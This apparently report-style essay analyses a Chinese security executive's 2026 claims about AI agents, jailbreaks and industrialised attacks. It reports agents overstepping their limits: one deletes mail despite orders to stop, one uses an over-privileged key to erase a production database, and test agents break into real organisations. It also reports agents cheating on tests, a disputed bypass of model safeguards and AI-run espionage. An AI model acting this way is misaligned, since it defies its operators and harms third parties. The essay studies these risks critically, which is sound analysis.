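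The problem Qi described could help to explain the open model servers. If a department installs Ollama on a spare machine, and ten suppliers each watch a different part of the network, it may be nobody's job to notice. But the number of suppliers is a poor measure of an organisation's security. Ten products run by a competent team could be safer than three that nobody monitors, and Li's report of the speech includes no comparison of break-ins between customers with many suppliers and those with few.

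Relying on fewer suppliers also has risks, because security products have flaws too, and a customer with only one supplier has less to fall back on when that supplier's product fails. The February magazine warned of ways to bypass the login on equipment from Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, two large American security companies, and Qi An Xin's testers had reached their client's model through the administrators' gateway. Qi asked for coordination, not a single supplier, but a company as large as his would be an obvious candidate for lead architect.

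Ouyang (2025) reported in *AI calls for more robust cybersecurity* that others at the conference also wanted more integrated defences and closer cooperation between government and business. According to 林, experts there warned that older protections were failing as AI agents spread.

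## 2026: agents and attacks on an industrial scale

By March 2026, Qi saw agents as the main problem in AI security. In his part of *打造智能经济新形态,激发全域性增长潜力* (2026), a Global Times feature with three contributors, he wrote that competition in AI had moved from large models to agents, and that making agents safe was a core task for security companies. He gave the example of a security director at Meta who asked OpenClaw, a popular agent, to clean up a mailbox and told it not to act without approval. As Qi told it, the agent began deleting anyway and continued despite three orders to stop, until the work e-mail was gone. He quoted with approval Elon Musk's remark that people were giving OpenClaw root access (complete control) to their whole lives.

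Qi took two proposals to the CPPCC that month, one of them on upgrading network security for AI. His summary of it lists four areas where existing protection had fallen behind: supervising AI applications from end to end, protecting digital assets, controlling identities and permissions, and countering threats. His 2024 proposal had mostly asked for money, and his 2025 proposal for mandatory rules. The new attention to permissions was justified, since OpenClaw could empty the mailbox only because its owner had given it permission to delete.

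### From handicraft to industry

In his BCS keynote on 2 June, Qi said that cybersecurity had once been a contest between people, but that large models, agents and above all Mythos had brought attacks into an industrial age (田, 2026, *网络安全面临千亿级增量空间*). Mythos is a line of Anthropic models unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Qi said that attacks were becoming faster, more automated and possible for ordinary people to carry out, while defences remained static, manual and scattered.

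Qi said it was unrealistic to catch up by getting better at finding flaws or by relying on security built into the AI itself. He again recommended endogenous security, now on three levels. Security products, which he compared to muscles, would do the physical work. Agents, the nerves, would direct them, and a large model, the brain, would share intelligence and make decisions. *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives* (Li, 2026) quotes him in English as calling this defence in depth "the inevitable path for upgrading cybersecurity in the AI era". All three levels use AI, so his warnings about flawed models apply to them too.

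Qi also expected three kinds of demand to surge, and they match the three roles rather well. According to 环球网's *BCS 2026* (2026), the first came from AI-driven attacks, the second from agents connected to valuable data, and the third from weaknesses in AI itself, such as poisoned models and hijacked instructions. But he presented them as markets, and told the audience that innovative, leading security companies would benefit most from the AI revolution in their industry.

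He argued that Chinese institutions spend too little on security. He said American civilian federal agencies had always put more than 15% of their IT budgets into it, compared with under 2% in China and a world average of 3.05%. But the American figure covers one group of government agencies, while the Chinese figure apparently covers the whole country, so the gap between similar institutions could be much smaller.

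### Who broke what in 72 hours?

On 22 June, at the start of a week of product launches, Qi said that hackers had broken through (突破) two new Anthropic models within 72 hours of their release. According to 王 and 晓风, he thought this confirmed that even the best models have security flaws and that attacks have moved from the "handicraft workshop" (手工作坊) to industrial production. In his view, institutions should therefore stop "running after flaws" and start "defending with flaws" (带着漏洞防).

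The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that hand questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards and limited access to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies.

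Soon after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that the restriction had failed within days (*Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, 2026). Anthropic maintained that Pliny's examples did not prove a real bypass of its core safeguards (VPNCentral, *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, 2026).

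A bypass also led the US government to impose export controls, though it isn't clear that this bypass was Pliny's. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026), meaning that it might work for certain requests but not all. According to Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, both models were no longer available by Friday 12 June. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

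Tuesday to Friday is about 72 hours, so Qi may have taken his figure from the time between release and withdrawal. The word "broken" is a bigger problem, because it could mean either getting round a model's safeguards or breaking into the company's servers. Someone who gets round the safeguards obtains answers the model should have withheld but uses the service much as any customer does, while someone who breaks into the servers might read customers' conversations or copy the model. The dispute in June was about safeguards, and neither Anthropic nor its critics described a break-in at its servers. Pliny's claim concerned only Fable 5, so "two models" probably counts one underlying model twice.

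Qi's first conclusion still holds after these corrections, because even by Anthropic's account someone found a gap in a leading model's safeguards within days. His second doesn't follow, because a researcher coaxing answers out of a chatbot is still working by hand. But a bypass could help attackers who work on an industrial scale by giving them access to a stronger model than its maker meant them to have.

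### What agents change

A hijacked chatbot gives a bad answer that somebody still has to act on, whereas a hijacked agent carries out the act itself. At BCS, Qi mentioned hijacked instructions in automated investment advice, mines and medicine, where a wrong action could cost money or injure someone. Wei Tao, the chief security technology officer of Ant Group, said at a computing conference that agents are clever but naive and very easy to mislead. He added that attackers could use an agent's knowledge base, databases and tools as stepping stones, according to China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026).

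An attacker can run many agents at once. In 赖 and 黄's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering describes groups of agents that share information, divide the work, strike several entry points simultaneously and adapt after each attempt. Such groups could carry out the "saturation" attacks that Qi warned of in 2025, because the attacker no longer needs another skilled person for each extra line of attack.

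What an agent can leak depends largely on its permissions. A chatbot that only answers questions can reveal its training data and whatever people or programs give it, but an agent can also retrieve more data itself. Qi said at BCS that institutions were gathering scattered designs and production methods into small collections of valuable data, then connecting agents to them. He said this creates value but also makes targeted theft easier for insiders and outsiders. Such theft can happen in a private deployment too, because the data and the agent are both inside the organisation.

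An accident in April 2026 showed how much damage one excessive permission can do. An engineer at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, gave a coding agent a routine problem in a test environment. The agent's login details didn't work, so it searched the company's code, found an access key with far too many rights and used it to delete a storage volume. This erased the production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to *2026年，Agent安全正在成为AI落地的“第一命题* (产业家, 2026). No attacker was involved, but one who controlled the agent might have used the same key to steal data.

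### How industrial are the attacks?

If attacks are now industrial, they should be cheap and repeatable, and each should need little skilled labour. According to 赖 and 黄, Zhou Hongyi of 360 said in June that Mythos had made finding flaws about a hundred times faster and cut the cost to less than a thousandth of what it had been.

Their report of the speech includes no measurements to support these figures, and 360 was launching its own flaw-finding system at the same conference. After finding a flaw, an intruder still has to get in through it and reach something valuable, so the low cost of finding flaws doesn't show that whole attacks have become cheap.

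Real attacks had become partly automated before Mythos. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes invented login details or exaggerated what it had found. Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product and published few technical details that outsiders could check. If its estimate is roughly right, attackers were already saving labour on an industrial scale in 2025, though with limited success.

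Amazon's cloud business blocked about 680,000 attempts to exploit software flaws in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to 钛媒体's *AI安全进入下半场，如何管住Agent？*. This ninefold rise in half a year fits Qi's account, but the totals cover only blocked attempts and don't separate AI-driven ones from older automated scanning.

Amazon's incident team had also become faster, cutting the time it took to assess an incident and decide on a response from more than 200 minutes to eight. At BCS, Luo Xiaoping, the head of information security at the carmaker BYD, had said that defence was still manual while attackers could break through in as little as 27 seconds. Luo was comparing the fastest attackers with ordinary defenders. Qi's description of defence as manual may be accurate for many of his customers, but not for Amazon.

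So there is some support for the part of Qi's claim about AI saving attackers labour, but it is much less clear how often such attacks succeed against real companies.

### Gateways, permissions and records

In Xinhua's interview *专访齐向东* (2026), Qi listed five products that Qi An Xin released between 22 and 26 June. Three mainly help defenders: an assistant that analyses threats, a "digital employee" for daily security work, and a system for developing security software. The other two, an AI gateway and an agent security platform, belong to the company's "security of AI" line.

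An AI gateway generally sits between a model and the people or programs that use it, and checks what passes both ways. It can stop an employee from sending a confidential contract to an outside chatbot, or flag a suspicious instruction in a document. It is less useful when a harmful request looks routine. An agent platform has to control actions as well as text, by limiting which tools an agent may use and recording what the agent does.

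The September 2026 design with Huawei Ascend combines these functions. According to 紫牛新闻, it checks exchanges with the model, controls the agent's skills and tools, records the agent's actions and assesses its security. Checking exchanges might have caught the supplier's hidden instruction to the imaginary manufacturer's agent, and the record would have helped the firm find the document responsible. A rule that a person must approve deletions would have saved the PocketOS database, but checking text probably would not have, since nobody had given the agent a malicious instruction.

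The design runs on the customer's own machines, so the company cut its security model, QAX-GPT, from 32 billion parameters to 7 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, this reduces the memory needed for the parameters from about 64 gigabytes to 14. The software also processes each question and generates its answer in separate jobs, and reuses work on text that several requests share.

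Qi An Xin reported that the small model kept 98.43% of the performance of the company's original, larger model in assessing threats. That figure doesn't measure how many hijacked agents the whole system would stop. The guard is also a language model that must read hostile text, so an attacker may try to mislead it too. Hard limits on tools are valuable partly because they still work when the guard makes a mistake.

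### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident", according to PBS. According to 产业家, OpenAI said on 26 August that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and also got into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI analysed more than 7 billion log entries to work out what had happened.

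PBS reported that OpenAI said its models had gone rogue. People had set the agents a hacking test, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. It had told the models to break into another machine and retrieve secret information in a fictional scenario, but had not told them to attack real organisations. Two of the victims told Anthropic that they had not noticed the break-ins. OpenAI found three more incidents of its own, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had paused testing while it improved isolation, according to Euronews (2026).

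These cases don't fit the three roles well. "Attack tool" comes closest for Hugging Face, but a tool's user wants the result, and OpenAI didn't want this one. "Leakage channel" covers part of the risk, because agents that got into OpenAI's research systems could have exposed what was stored there. The scheme needs a fourth role for an agent that becomes an attacker while pursuing a task somebody gave it for another purpose.

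This gap makes little practical difference for Hugging Face, because endogenous security is meant to limit any intruder's reach, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. OpenAI, however, was running the agents itself and needed to keep them inside the test. A company could easily overlook this need if it only considers how outsiders might attack its model, misuse it or steal data through it.

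Another division, common in China by 2026, does include it. Hu Xia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory separates risks that arise inside an AI system, such as invented facts and unexplainable decisions, from risks that come from its misuse, China Youth Daily reported. Xi Jinping made a similar distinction in his July speech at WAIC, which also contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The Chinese word for these internal risks, 内生 ("endogenous"), also appears in Qi's term "endogenous security", where it describes the protection.

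Qi briefly addresses AI acting against its operators' wishes. The OpenClaw story is a clear example, and at BCS he listed "runaway decisions" (决策失控) beside hijacked instructions. Both statements came before the Hugging Face break-in. In March he attributed the new risks mainly to AI becoming "superhuman" (超人化), but this does not adequately explain why an agent would mishandle a mailbox. He then treated these risks as a security problem that his industry could solve, and promised work on agents in education, daily life, work, management and innovation. On 16 July, the day before WAIC opened, he signed an agreement with Kazakhstan's AI ministry that includes building AI security laboratories, according to the financial newspaper 证券时报.

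### Zhou Hongyi and Xiao Xinguang

In an October interview, 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), Zhou Hongyi of 360 called loss of control over agents certain and unavoidable. He said that bad people may misuse an agent and random errors may mislead it, but he worried most about training that rewards a model for completing tasks, because an agent with a strong goal may take a harmful step to reach it. In 360's own tests, agents that found the answers stored in another folder used them to cheat. He explained the American companies' incidents in the same way, saying that to hit a mock target or raise their scores, the agents had found methods no person would have expected.

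Calling loss of control "certain" is easier to defend because Zhou defines the term broadly. He compared it to losing control of a pet, where the consequences depend on whether the pet is a mouse or a tiger. He did not expect very serious results from today's agents. He also thought that American companies had exaggerated their incidents, both for publicity and to encourage rules that would hold back competitors, though he didn't think they had made them up.

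Zhou and Qi disagree about finding flaws. Zhou also described craft turning into industry, but he concluded that China needs its own Mythos to find its flaws first, whereas Qi had told BCS that defenders could not restore the balance this way. Each man's position suits what his company sells. In June, 360 launched a flaw-finding system that it said had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%, according to 财经网's *周鸿祎* (2026), a page of company publicity. The low share doesn't prove that the rest were false, since many may have been awaiting review. 紫牛新闻 reported that the total had passed 10,000 by September. Zhou accepts that nobody will find every flaw, and 360 also sells automated defence, so in practice the two men recommend much the same combination with different emphasis.

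Xiao Xinguang, the chairman of the security company Antiy, is closer to Qi. In Science and Technology Daily's *跳出“模型唯大论” 持续提升体系化防御能力* (2026), he argued that a larger model alone will not secure a network. He described a defender's ability as the product of the model, the software that controls the agent, the information it receives, its tools, the resources of the network it protects, and the rules for its work. If one factor is close to zero, a better model hardly helps. Even an excellent model will miss whatever happens in half the network if it has no data from there. Xiao gave no units or measurements, so the product is a way of thinking about the problem, but it explains why Qi's customers with disconnected equipment might gain little from buying a better model.

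Xiao also said defensive agents need limited goals, controlled permissions and a complete record of their actions. His colleague Guan Mochen, Antiy's chief technology officer, added that written instructions are only a soft limit and can't reliably constrain an agent, so engineers must build hard limits. The Meta director had relied on a written instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the mail.
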